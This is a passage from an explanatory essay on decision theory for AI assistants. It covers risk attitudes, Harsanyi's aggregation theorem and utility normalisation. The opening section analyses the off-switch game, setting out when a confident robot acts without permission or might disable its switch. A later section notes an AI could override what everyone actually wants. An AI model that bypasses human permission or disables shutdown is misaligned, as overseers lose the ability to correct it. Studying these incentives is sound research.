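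The incentive can disappear if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes with the same curve as Chen and Liu, π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β at 1, the person allows a good night train 73% of the time and a bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.34 at the original odds, so the robot still waits. At 95% confidence, waiting is worth 0.68 and acting alone 0.85, so the robot goes ahead without permission. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

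Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance that the person permits the action rises with its utility, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is unsure of the action's utility and the person's choices respond strongly to that utility. It is less attractive when the robot is confident that the action is good or bad, or when the person often overrules it. The researchers' example is a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

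Several other assumptions matter as much:

- The robot must be uncertain. If it is sure of U, waiting is optimal only when the person never makes a mistake.
- The person must be its only source of information. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide.
- Its beliefs must leave room for the truth. A robot that gives no probability to an action being harmful will take any attempt to stop it as a mistake.

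In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

Later theory has mostly studied people who are less than fully rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulates the problem for a robot that can't always trust the person's judgment. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate the person's utilities. If the person is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities. The paper concludes that designers should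 avoid machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. A reward model that outputs one score with no measure of confidence is one such model. But uncertainty is necessary rather than sufficient, since the night-train assistant was still uncertain, at 95% confidence, when it went ahead.

These theorems cover one-off decisions by a system that maximises its estimate of the person's utility. They don't show whether a trained system does this, which is an empirical question.

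An assistant can also offer a shortlist, which takes Ana less effort to answer than an open question and leaves the decision with her. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, analyse a user who chooses among three routes and mistakes the second-best for the best 10% of the time. An assistant that ranked the routes exactly as the user does would show the top two, and the user would still choose wrongly 10% of the time. If the assistant shows the best and the worst instead, the user always picks the best. An assistant that ranks the routes differently from the user can therefore help more than one that agrees. The benefit depends on the best route being on the list, which is hard to guarantee when the user's utilities are uncertain. Still, a designer could reasonably prefer shortlists of clearly different options.

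### Whether the utilities already include caution

So far, the assistant has valued every lottery at its average utility. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that an AI agent also needs to know its user's attitude to risk. They imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Each can try the fashionable restaurant, with a 50% chance of getting a table, or go to the mediocre one, where a table is certain. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate goes to the mediocre one.

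Kate's preferences are impossible if "value" means vNM utility. If going hungry has utility 0, her choice implies that the mediocre dinner has at least half the utility of the better one. Clatterbuck and colleagues must therefore mean a value measured by something other than gambles, such as ratings.

Designers who overlook this can count a person's caution twice. Suppose they take Ana's 0.7 from a standard gamble and then, because most people are risk-averse, add the weighting r(p) = p² from Buchak's theory. The value of the 75% connection falls to 0.56, and the assistant refuses a gamble that Ana said she would take. If she does weight chances this way, her answer means that the delay has a utility of 0.7² = 0.49, so the connection is still the better choice at 0.56.

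A separate attitude to risk matters when the numbers being maximised are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma (2022) notes that designers usually build a system to maximise the expected value of an objective, such as lives or fuel saved. This makes the system risk-neutral about that objective, a choice she thinks deserves much more scrutiny.

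### Using the person's own attitude

Suppose a patient has to choose between losing two years of life for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18. She values each year equally but prefers the certain loss, even though she would lose only 1.8 years on average with the gamble. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma distinguishes three views about how someone else should choose for her. The first allows them to use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. The second requires them to use some fixed attitude, such as neutrality, and the third requires them to use hers.

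The case for respecting Ana's caution depends largely on why she is cautious. Suppose the decision-maker picks the gamble and she loses no years. If she was cautious only to keep as many years as possible, she got what she wanted. The reasons for respecting her attitude to risk are then weaker, and Thoma points out that a cautious person might like or tolerate someone bolder acting for her. If Ana also minds being exposed to the risk, the gamble was bad for her in that respect however it turned out, and the usual reasons for respecting people's values apply to her attitude to risk too. An assistant could find out which reason she has by asking whether she would want it to take risks that she would decline herself.

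People don't follow any one of these rules when they choose for others. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's decisions for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. In some settings people were more cautious for others than for themselves, and in some they were less cautious. A system trained to imitate human advisers would probably be just as inconsistent.

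Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an AI's attitude to risk should depend on its role. A proxy agent, which sends emails or arranges meetings in the user's name, should copy the user's attitude. An off-the-shelf tool can have a fixed attitude chosen by its developer, as long as users can see its record and choose from a range of tools. They compare this with choosing an investment fund. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one with a maximum loss of 44%. They also describe several compromises between these models, such as a default that adjusts partway towards the user's attitude, or an AI that copies the user's attitude within limits. The limits would prevent it from copying, for example, a driver who wants to go 30 mph over the speed limit.

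Copying a user's attitude to risk requires measuring it. One common method, from a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, is to offer people ten choices between a safe lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one paying $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payment picks the safe lottery four times and then switches. Across the conditions tested, 56–81% of participants were more cautious than that and 6–15% were less cautious.

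A score from such a test may not carry over to other decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that hypothetical choices fail to predict real ones and that different methods give inconsistent results for the same person. They also advise against fitting any one formal theory of risk as if it were true. Farmers in India who faced lotteries for real money grew more cautious as the stakes rose, so choices over a few dollars may reveal little about how someone would treat their retirement savings. Ana's assistant would be safer asking lottery questions about the outcomes it will deal with than applying a general risk score to them.

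### When the attitude is unknown

Buchak proposes using the person's own attitude to risk where we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Suppose a new user's utility for an hour's delay is 0.7, and reasonable attitudes run from r(p) = p to r(p) = p². A 75% chance of making the connection is worth between 0.56 and 0.75 to the user. The assistant should use the lower value, which is below 0.7, and rebook. A 90% chance is worth at least 0.81 even on the most cautious reasonable attitude, so the assistant should take the gamble.

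Buchak favors a cautious default because nobody could reasonably fault us for being too careful on their behalf, but they could fault us for taking a risk they would have refused. Thoma finds this asymmetry unexplained. A user who misses a good opportunity because an assistant was too cautious also has a complaint. Hecht (2021), cited by Thoma, goes further, arguing that taking risks for someone can be right when only a gamble could bring them up to a minimally decent life. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) connected the problem to fairness, arguing that taking a risk for another person is closely related to distributing benefits and burdens among several people. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to using the cautious default for future generations.

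For an assistant, the cautious default makes most sense as a temporary setting. It protects new users from losses they never agreed to, but its disadvantages add up with every decision, so the assistant should replace it as soon as the user has answered a few questions.

### One user or ten thousand

Suppose a company runs assistants for 10,000 travellers, each of whom can pay $15 extra for a flexible ticket or face a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The average loss without the ticket is only $10. Flexible tickets for everyone would cost $150,000, while going without them would cost about $100,000. If the losses are independent, the chance that going without turns out more expensive is below one in 100,000. Going without is therefore better judged by the total cost, even though every traveller would rather pay the $15 than take the risk.

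Thoma's moral proxy problem is the question of whether an AI system acts for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of copies will choose. In her main example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma considers that reasonable. But over 100 independent emergencies, the safe policy saves 100 people and the risky one saves 150 on average. She puts the chance that the risky policy saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%, and an exact calculation gives about 0.04%. She concludes that a system acting for the designers should be risk-neutral in each emergency, while one acting for an individual should be able to avoid risk. The designers have to decide whether to evaluate choices one at a time or together. Evaluating them one at a time almost certainly leads to more deaths,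 but evaluating them together imposes risks in matters where people used to decide for themselves.

The two examples differ in who gains from the better total. Someone equally likely to be any of the four accident victims has a 25% chance of rescue under the safe policy and 37.5% under the risky one, so each potential victim has a reason to want the risky policy. The travellers have no such reason to go without flexible tickets, because although doing so saves $50,000 overall, about 100 of them lose $1,000 each and are not reimbursed from the savings. If the company charged everyone $12 and covered the losses itself, all the travellers would be better off than with the $15 ticket. Unless the company does something like that, the assistant should buy each traveller the ticket they want.

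The favourable total also depends on the risks being independent, which is doubtful when copies of one system make all the decisions. If the true chance of loss is 2% and every copy estimates it at 1%, going without the tickets costs about $200,000, and having more travellers doesn't help.

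## Adding up different people's utilities

The ticket company could buy each traveller a different ticket, but often a single choice affects several people who want different things. Suppose one assistant is planning a day that Ana and Ben will spend together in a city.

| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 0 |
| Football match | 0 | 1 |
| Boat trip | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Museum | 0.4 | 0.4 |
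| Staying in the hotel | 0 | 0 |

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up different people's utilities. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he showed that under a few conditions the collective objective has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people. In the version that the philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, there are three conditions:

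- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
- The collective preferences, which the assistant acts on, also satisfy them, over the same lotteries. (People who disagree about the probabilities need separate treatment.)
- Unanimity: if everyone likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, then p is collectively at least as good. If someone also strictly prefers p, then p is collectively better.

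Write Uᵢ(p) for person i's expected utility from lottery p. If the conditions hold, there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ such that the collective preferences rank lotteries by

V(p) = w₁U₁(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p).

Ana and Ben's day shows why. Suppose the collective utilities are 0 for the hotel, 0.6 for the concert and 0.4 for the match. To find the boat trip's collective utility, we can compare it with a lottery that gives a 50% chance of the concert, a 30% chance of the match and a 20% chance of the hotel. Ana's expected utility from the lottery is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.3, the same as from the boat trip. Both are indifferent between the two options, so by unanimity the options are collectively equal. The collective preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, so the lottery's collective utility is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42. The boat trip's must also be 0.42, which is 0.6 times Ana's utility plus 0.4 times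 Ben's.

The general proof has the same steps:

1. If two lotteries give every person the same expected utility, unanimity makes them collectively equal. V(p) therefore depends only on the list of expected utilities, and we can write it as F(U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)).
2. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages everyone's expected utility, and it averages V too. So F of the average of two lists is the average of F over the two lists, and the same goes for any other proportions.
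3. A function that respects averages in this way is linear, which means a weighted sum plus a constant. The constant only moves the zero point, so we can drop it.
4. Raising one person's expected utility while leaving the others' alone must raise V, so the weights are positive. (If two people have identical preferences, no lottery does this. The weights are then not unique, but positive ones still exist.)

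The result depends on which form of unanimity we require. If we require only that the collective be indifferent whenever everyone is, steps 1 to 3 still work, but the weights can be negative. An assistant that tried to make Ana and Ben as unhappy as possible would meet this requirement. If we require only that the collective share any strict preference that everyone holds, the objective need not be a weighted sum. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) cites the economist John Weymark for this result. For example, if Ana's and Ben's preferences were exact opposites, they would never share a strict preference, so any objective would meet the requirement. The objective must be a weighted sum if there is at least one pair of options where everyone strictly prefers the same one. If everyone prefers the boat trip to the hotel and is indifferent between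 two other options, mixing a tiny chance of the boat trip into one and of the hotel into the other makes everyone prefer the first.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of unanimity still lead to something close to a weighted sum of people's utilities.

### The cost of using another rule

Suppose the designers want the assistant to look after whoever does worse, so they have it maximise the expected value of the lower of the two utilities. It could toss a coin between the concert and the match, which gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each. But however the coin lands, one of them gets 0, so the expected minimum is 0. The museum has a minimum of 0.4, so the assistant books it, though both Ana and Ben prefer the coin toss.

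By Harsanyi's theorem, any objective that satisfies the vNM axioms but isn't a weighted sum of people's utilities with positive weights violates unanimity for some pair of lotteries. Rules based only on inequality can violate unanimity even when no lotteries are involved. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives two people losses of 1 and 2 with one that gives them losses of 3 each. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first option and 0 for the second, so a system that minimised it would choose the second, which is worse for both people.

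Choosing the museum is easier to defend than the Gini index is. Greaves cites work by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who argue that we should decide as we would with full information. If the assistant knew that the coin would land on the concert, it would be choosing between (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), and an egalitarian would pick the museum. The same is true if the coin would land on the match. By this argument, the assistant should also choose the museum when it doesn't know how the coin will land, even though Ana and Ben both prefer the toss, because they agree only while neither knows who will lose.

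How convincing this is probably depends on the stakes. It seems meddlesome to overrule two adults who would both rather toss a coin to decide on their day out. If losing the toss would leave one of them destitute, the fact that both agreed to it beforehand is a weaker reason to go ahead.

### How the theorem entered AI alignment

Alignment researchers became interested in the theorem because of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Some of these wishes would presumably still conflict, so the AI would need a way to combine them. Supporters of a weighted sum cited Harsanyi to argue that any other objective risks a choice that is worse for everyone. They also opposed adding a term for equality, arguing that equality is good only because people are risk-averse,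 and that each person's utilities already include this.

Critics replied that showing an AI would choose badly in some conceivable lottery is not a decisive objection. How likely the AI is to face that lottery and how much people would lose also matter.

A more serious reply is that maximizing a weighted sum can leave people worse off than they would have been without the AI. Suppose two factions each get utility 1 if they control at least 90% of the universe and 0 otherwise. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that puts slightly more weight on one faction will give that faction everything, and the other's chance falls from 30% to zero. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, which both would prefer to fighting, but a weighted sum never ranks the toss above both of the options that give one faction everything. One proposed fix was to require that nobody be worse off in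 expectation than without the AI. But that would also protect unjust advantages. Freeing slaves leaves the slaveholder worse off, and few people would count that against the AI.

Recent papers on training AI systems use the theorem more briefly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite it to justify considering only weighted sums. They state the condition about unanimous indifference, which allows negative weights, but their weights are never negative. Adding the stronger unanimity condition would fix this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite the theorem to support training a language model on the population's average utility. An average gives everyone equal weight, which doesn't follow from Harsanyi's conditions.

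Both papers also add up utilities inferred from comparisons between pairs of options, with no lotteries, so these may not be vNM utilities.

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* applies the theorem to different measures of accuracy and fairness instead of people. If an overall score for a prediction algorithm satisfies the corresponding conditions, it must be a linear combination of the utilities attached to those measures. This avoids questions about people's welfare, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

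### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it doesn't, and Weymark developed the objection. The theorem adds up vNM utilities, but nothing in it connects them with how well anyone's life goes. For example, Ben's utility for an hour's delay is 0.9, but his welfare might be only 0.7 on the same scale.

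Weymark added that even the linear form depends on a convention. We could represent Ana's preferences by the square of her expected utility, which ranks all lotteries in the same order. The collective objective would then contain the square root of her number, so it would no longer be a weighted sum of the numbers we chose to represent people's preferences.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a formal reply. They start with a traditional utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, W₁ + … + Wₙ, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By the theorem, the extended ranking maximises a sum of vNM utilities, u₁ + … + uₙ, with the weights already included. Both sums must put sure outcomes in the same order, so

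u₁ + … + uₙ = f(W₁ + … + Wₙ)

for some increasing function f. Now move one unit of welfare from Ben to Ana. The total on the right doesn't change, so Ana's vNM utility must rise by as much as Ben's falls, whatever levels they started from. This is possible only if each uᵢ is a straight-line function of Wᵢ. The vNM utilities therefore measure welfare after all, up to scale and zero point. (The proof requires that different people's welfare can vary independently.)

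Sen's supporters can still reject the assumption about lotteries. Suppose Ben's welfare from the delay is 0.7 and he is the only person affected. A utilitarian who maximises expected welfare takes the 75% connection for him, which violates unanimity because Ben prefers the delay. Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument applies only if the utilitarian defers to Ben's attitude to risk.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, "well-being" probably didn't refer to one precise numerical scale, so Harsanyi was making a vague idea exact rather than confusing two exact ones. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She seems right about the history, but the choice of scale still affects what the AI does, as in Ben's booking.

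In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds their defence of Harsanyi normatively inadequate.

Designers who aim to serve people's preferences can set most of this aside, because unanimity about those preferences is what they want. But they need a further argument to claim that their system maximises total welfare.

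### Tossing a coin for a prize

With equal weights, total utility is 1 for the concert, the match, or a coin toss between the two. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both people a chance. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Larry Epstein, Uzi Segal and Fleurbaey among the economists who later pursued this concern about fair distribution.

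Diamond's preference violates independence, which requires that if the concert and the match are equally good for the pair, a mixture of the two is just as good as either one. Designers can build an assistant that shares his preference by having it maximise the lower of the two people's *expected* utilities. That comes to 0.5 for the toss, 0.4 for the museum and 0 for the concert or the match alone, so the assistant tosses the coin. But if the coin picks the concert, going to the concert now scores 0 and another toss scores 0.5, so the assistant tosses again. The same happens after every toss, and it never books anything. It needs a rule that makes it stick to the result. Hall and colleagues treat the choice between equal expected outcomes and equal realised outcomes as one that engineers have to make when they design automated systems for sharing resources.

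A common reply to Diamond is that the outcomes need a fuller description. If Ben would mind the concert less after losing a fair toss, his utility for it might be 0.1 instead of 0. If the same is true of Ana and the match, the toss has a total of 1.1, so it ranks higher under a weighted sum. This reply works only when people care about the procedure. Another problem is that if designers can redescribe outcomes whenever an axiom gives the wrong answer, they can make any behaviour consistent with the axioms.

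The assistant could also toss a coin whenever two options tie, but exact ties are rare. If Ana's weight is 0.51 and Ben's is 0.49, the assistant picks the concert, and if they face the same choice every weekend, it picks the concert every weekend. The designers can avoid some of this by asking Ana and Ben about whole seasons instead of single days, because Ana's thirtieth concert probably matters less to her than Ben's first match does to him. Or they could draw the weights by lot once, before the assistant starts work. Both people would then have had a chance, and the assistant would still be maximising a weighted sum.

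The sum also doesn't reflect how a total is spread over large groups. In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that a benefit to a million similar people is exactly a million times as good as the same benefit to one of them, so a large enough group outweighs everything else. Suppose a bus could leave a minute early, which is worth 0.001 to each of 1,000 passengers along the route, but one person would then miss a flight and lose 0.9. With equal weights, the bus leaves early because the total gain of 1 exceeds the loss of 0.9. Designers who find this unacceptable can limit harm to individuals, but they give up some total utility by doing so.

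### Preferences that perhaps shouldn't count

Under unanimity, every preference counts, whatever the reason for it. Suppose 20 people dislike Ben, and each would gain 0.02 from seeing him stranded, while Ben would lose 0.3. With equal weights, the total rises by 0.1 if the assistant strands him. Goodwill also distorts the total. If five friends want Ben to be happy, their utilities rise with his, so his interests count for more than those of someone without friends.

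Harsanyi thought that malice and envy should not count, and that an observer should consider the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. Karnofsky likewise leans towards what a person would want if well informed. Correcting for factual mistakes is often easy. If Ana wants to go to the concert because she has the wrong band in mind, the assistant can tell her who is playing and ask again.

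Preferences that people have adapted to deprivation are harder to handle. Suppose a woman whose family never let her study gives staying at home a utility of 0.95 and a college place 1, while another applicant gives them 0.4 and 1. Total utility is higher if the other applicant gets the place. The first woman may know all the relevant facts, so more information won't necessarily change her preferences. A year at college might, but then the designers have to decide whether to count her preferences from before or after that year.

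*Position* (2026) proposes putting a non-negotiable floor first and accepting that it rules out a vast number of actual human preferences. This is a clear rule for malicious preferences, but it helps less with adapted ones, because people with adapted preferences ask for too little.

Harsanyi's theorem applies equally well to laundered preferences, but the unanimity condition then covers only those preferences. An AI could go against what everybody actually wants because it calculates that they would all want something else if they were better informed. People who liked the theorem because it ruled out such choices lose that guarantee.

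### The weights and who is included

Harsanyi's conditions allow any positive weights. The concert ranks above the match if Ana's weight is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4, and below it if the weights are swapped. "Equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the two utility scales, because multiplying Ana's utilities by 10 has the same effect as multiplying her weight by 10. Harsanyi's theorem also applies to only one set of preferences at a time, so it allows the designers to change Ben's weight if Ana changes her mind about museums. Peitler and Schlag (2024) explain in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that determining the weights requires additional axioms. Choosing the weights requires an interpersonal comparison of utility or a rule that stands in for one.

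The designers also have to decide whose utilities to add. The theorem holds for any group, whether that is Ana and Ben alone, everyone in the city, or a company's shareholders. Anyone outside the group effectively gets a weight of zero. In RLHF, people can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. If a developer trains one reward model on the pooled judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting system follows some implicit way of combining those judgments, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, rather than society's preferences.

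Karnofsky thinks many of the biggest disputes about utilitarianism concern who counts, with candidates including animals, future people and perhaps computer programs. People also change over time. A five-year-old whose family might emigrate could grow into an adult who is glad the family left or one who is glad it stayed, and each might find the alternative unacceptable. Some philosophers respond by treating each person at each moment as a separate individual, which makes the group larger and the view less intuitive. If the group is infinite, the sum of its members' utilities may not exist.

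### When the AI's choices change who exists

The theorem compares how the same people fare under different options, so it gives no guidance if an AI's choices affect who is born. A person who would never exist has no preferences from which to derive a utility. The zero point of the utility scale also starts to matter, because adding 5 to the utility of every possible new person can make creating them look worthwhile.

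Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that this is a serious problem for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as medical decision support or autonomous weapons. Population ethicists have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy several conditions at once that most people find compelling. A version of Derek Parfit's example shows the conflict. The numbers are levels of welfare, and a life just above 0 is barely worth living.

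| | The million people alive now | Another billion people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 each | never exist | 100 million |
| Mixed | 101 each | 1 each | 1,101 million |
| Large | 2 each | 2 each | 2,002 million |

Many people would accept three judgments about these populations:

- Mixed is better than Small, because everyone alive now gains and the additional lives are worth living.
- Large is better than Mixed, because the same people exist, the total is higher and everyone gets an equal share.
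- Small is better than Large, because a million excellent lives are better than a huge number of lives that are barely worth living.

Together, these judgments form a cycle. An AI that maximises total welfare must reject the last one, and an AI that maximises average welfare must reject the first. Any other utility function, including one the AI learns from people's answers, will violate at least one of them.

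Eckersley concludes that such systems shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense, and explores two kinds of uncertain objective. The first is a partial order, in which the AI leaves some comparisons open. It must leave at least two of the three open, because any two of them together imply the opposite of the third. The second is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the judgments, so the judgments' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. With n incompatible conditions, at least one therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is a third in this example. Eckersley ends with two unproven conjectures about how uncertainty in an AI's objectives relates to severe unintended consequences.

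An AI with an uncertain objective still needs a rule for choosing. Suppose it gives a probability of one third to each of the three rankings that violate exactly one judgment. Then Mixed is better than Small, Large is better than Mixed, and Small is better than Large, each with probability 2/3. If the AI always switches to the option that is more likely to be better, it will go from Small to Mixed to Large and back to Small, which is the same cycle as before. If it instead assigns utilities to the options under each ranking and averages them, it has a utility function again and must violate one of the judgments. Eckersley's proposal therefore seems most useful for an AI that responds to uncertainty by leaving irreversible decisions about populations to people, who would still have to decide which of the three judgments to give up.

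## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem leaves each person's weight open, so an assistant that adds up utilities also needs to know how Ana's numbers compare with Ben's. Suppose the two are planning a weekend together and have given the assistant these utilities:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A: hiking in the mountains | 1 | 0.1 |
| B: a cabin by a lake | 0.8 | 0.25 |
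| C: a city break | 0.05 | 1 |
| D: staying at home | 0 | 0 |

Ben's choices don't determine the scale of his utilities, so we can multiply them by any positive k. The totals become 1 + 0.1k for A, 0.8 + 0.25k for B and 0.05 + k for C. A has the highest total if k is below about 1.06, and C does if k is above that. Changing the zero points doesn't affect the order. B never has the highest total, because a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C gives Ana 0.81 and Ben 0.28, more than B gives either of them.

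Comparisons between people can still be meaningful. We know that a broken leg is worse for Ben than a cold cup of coffee is for Ana, but we know it from experience of pain and from how people behave when they are hurt, not from their choices between lotteries. Designers can't make a judgment like that for every pair of users and every decision, so they usually adopt a normalisation, a rule that fixes each person's scale in advance.

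### Utility monsters

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice other people make than they lose. Maximising total utility would then mean sacrificing everyone to the monster.

Nobody counts as a utility monster on vNM utilities alone, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary. Anyone who claims that some being is a utility monster must be measuring something else, such as how intensely it feels pleasure. That claim might be true, but it needs separate evidence.

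A normalisation can still give some people much more influence than others. Suppose there are 100 options. Ana likes one of them and is indifferent among the other 99, while Ben likes half and dislikes the other half. If we set both their scales to run from 0 to 1, the difference between an option they like and one they don't is 1 for each of them. If we instead give their utilities a variance of 1, that difference becomes about 10 for Ana and 2 for Ben. Ana then counts as much as five people like Ben on the one option she cares about.

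### Equal range

The simplest normalisation sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best option at 1:

vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

The assistant then adds up the results. Because the table above already uses this scale, the totals are 1.10 for A and 1.05 for both B and C, so the assistant books the hike.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. Arrow proved that no acceptable rule satisfies all his original axioms. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of this axiom that makes the collective ranking ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Some such change is unavoidable if comparisons between people have to come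 from preferences alone, because Ana's ranking of A above B doesn't show how strong her preference is. We learn that only from how she compares A and B with other options.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler set of axioms. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and ask about an exchange rate: if Ana's chance of her best outcome instead of her worst rises by one percentage point, how far could Ben's chance fall before the change was no longer a collective improvement? They require three things of this rate:

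- It depends only on Ana's and Ben's preferences, not on anyone else's. This rules out extra weight for people whose tastes are unusual in the group.
- It doesn't change when people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others. Together with the first condition, this rules out giving someone less weight because of what they prefer.
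- It treats everyone symmetrically.

The exchange rate must then be one to one for every pair, which is the equal-range rule. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of how a planner might behave and don't argue that a planner should satisfy them.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one condition to Harsanyi's. If Ana prefers lottery p to lottery q, Ben prefers q to p equally strongly, and everyone else is indifferent, then an impartial planner should be indifferent too. If each preference has strength d, then by Harsanyi's theorem, moving from q to p changes the collective total by w(Ana)·d − w(Ben)·d, where w is the weight on each person's utility. Impartiality requires this change to be 0, so the two weights must be equal. The same argument works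 for every pair of people whose preferences are different enough for such lotteries to exist.

The argument depends on the definition of "equally strongly", which Karni and Weymark take to mean an equal difference on the 0-to-1 scale. If we defined it as an equal difference on scales with the same variance, the same proof would give the equal-variance rule. Karni and Weymark call their definition a normative judgment that treats everybody as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

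Assuming that everyone's utilities span the same range can be unfair when there are few options. Suppose four people share a train compartment and must decide whether to play music. Three would slightly enjoy it, and the fourth has a migraine. With only two options, each person's utilities are 0 and 1, so adding them up gives the same result as a majority vote, and the music plays. Measuring preferences against a wider range of outcomes helps. If everyone's scale runs from a night in hospital to a perfect day, the three might gain 0.01 each from the music while the fourth loses 0.2, so the music stays off.

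### Equal variance

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argued in 2020 for a different normalisation, for comparing people and also for comparing moral theories when someone is unsure which is right. It divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation:

vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x)/σᵢ, where σᵢ² is the average of (uᵢ(x) − mean of uᵢ)² over the options.

Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation is meant to give everybody an equal say. We can treat a person's utilities, after subtracting their mean, as a vector with one coordinate per option. Someone who is indifferent to everything has a vector of length zero. Dividing by the standard deviation gives all the other vectors the same length, so everyone else is equally far from indifference. Scaling utilities to an equal range depends only on a person's best and worst options, while this rule takes all of them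 into account.

Ana's standard deviation is 0.444 and Ben's is 0.393. His is smaller because he cares little about the differences among three of the four options. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives totals of 2.51 for A, 2.44 for B and 2.66 for C, so the assistant books the city break. Compared with equal range, this has the same effect as multiplying Ben's utilities by 1.13, which is above the switching point of 1.06.

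The variance also depends on how the options are weighted. The formula above weights them equally, but designers could instead weight them by how likely they are to come up. The two methods could give different results for the same preferences.

### What happens when someone adds an option

Suppose the travel company adds option E, a weekend of caving. Ben likes it as much as staying at home. Ana dreads it, and on her old scale its utility is −0.25. Nobody would choose it, but it is now her worst option, so rescaling by equal range moves her other utilities closer together.

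| | Ana, rescaled | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hiking | 1 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| B: lake | 0.84 | 0.25 | 1.09 |
| C: city | 0.24 | 1 | **1.24** |
| D: home | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| E: caving | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant switches from the hike to the city break because someone offered a caving trip that neither Ana nor Ben wants. Ana's utility gap between the first two trips falls from 0.95 to 0.76, while Ben's stays at 0.9.

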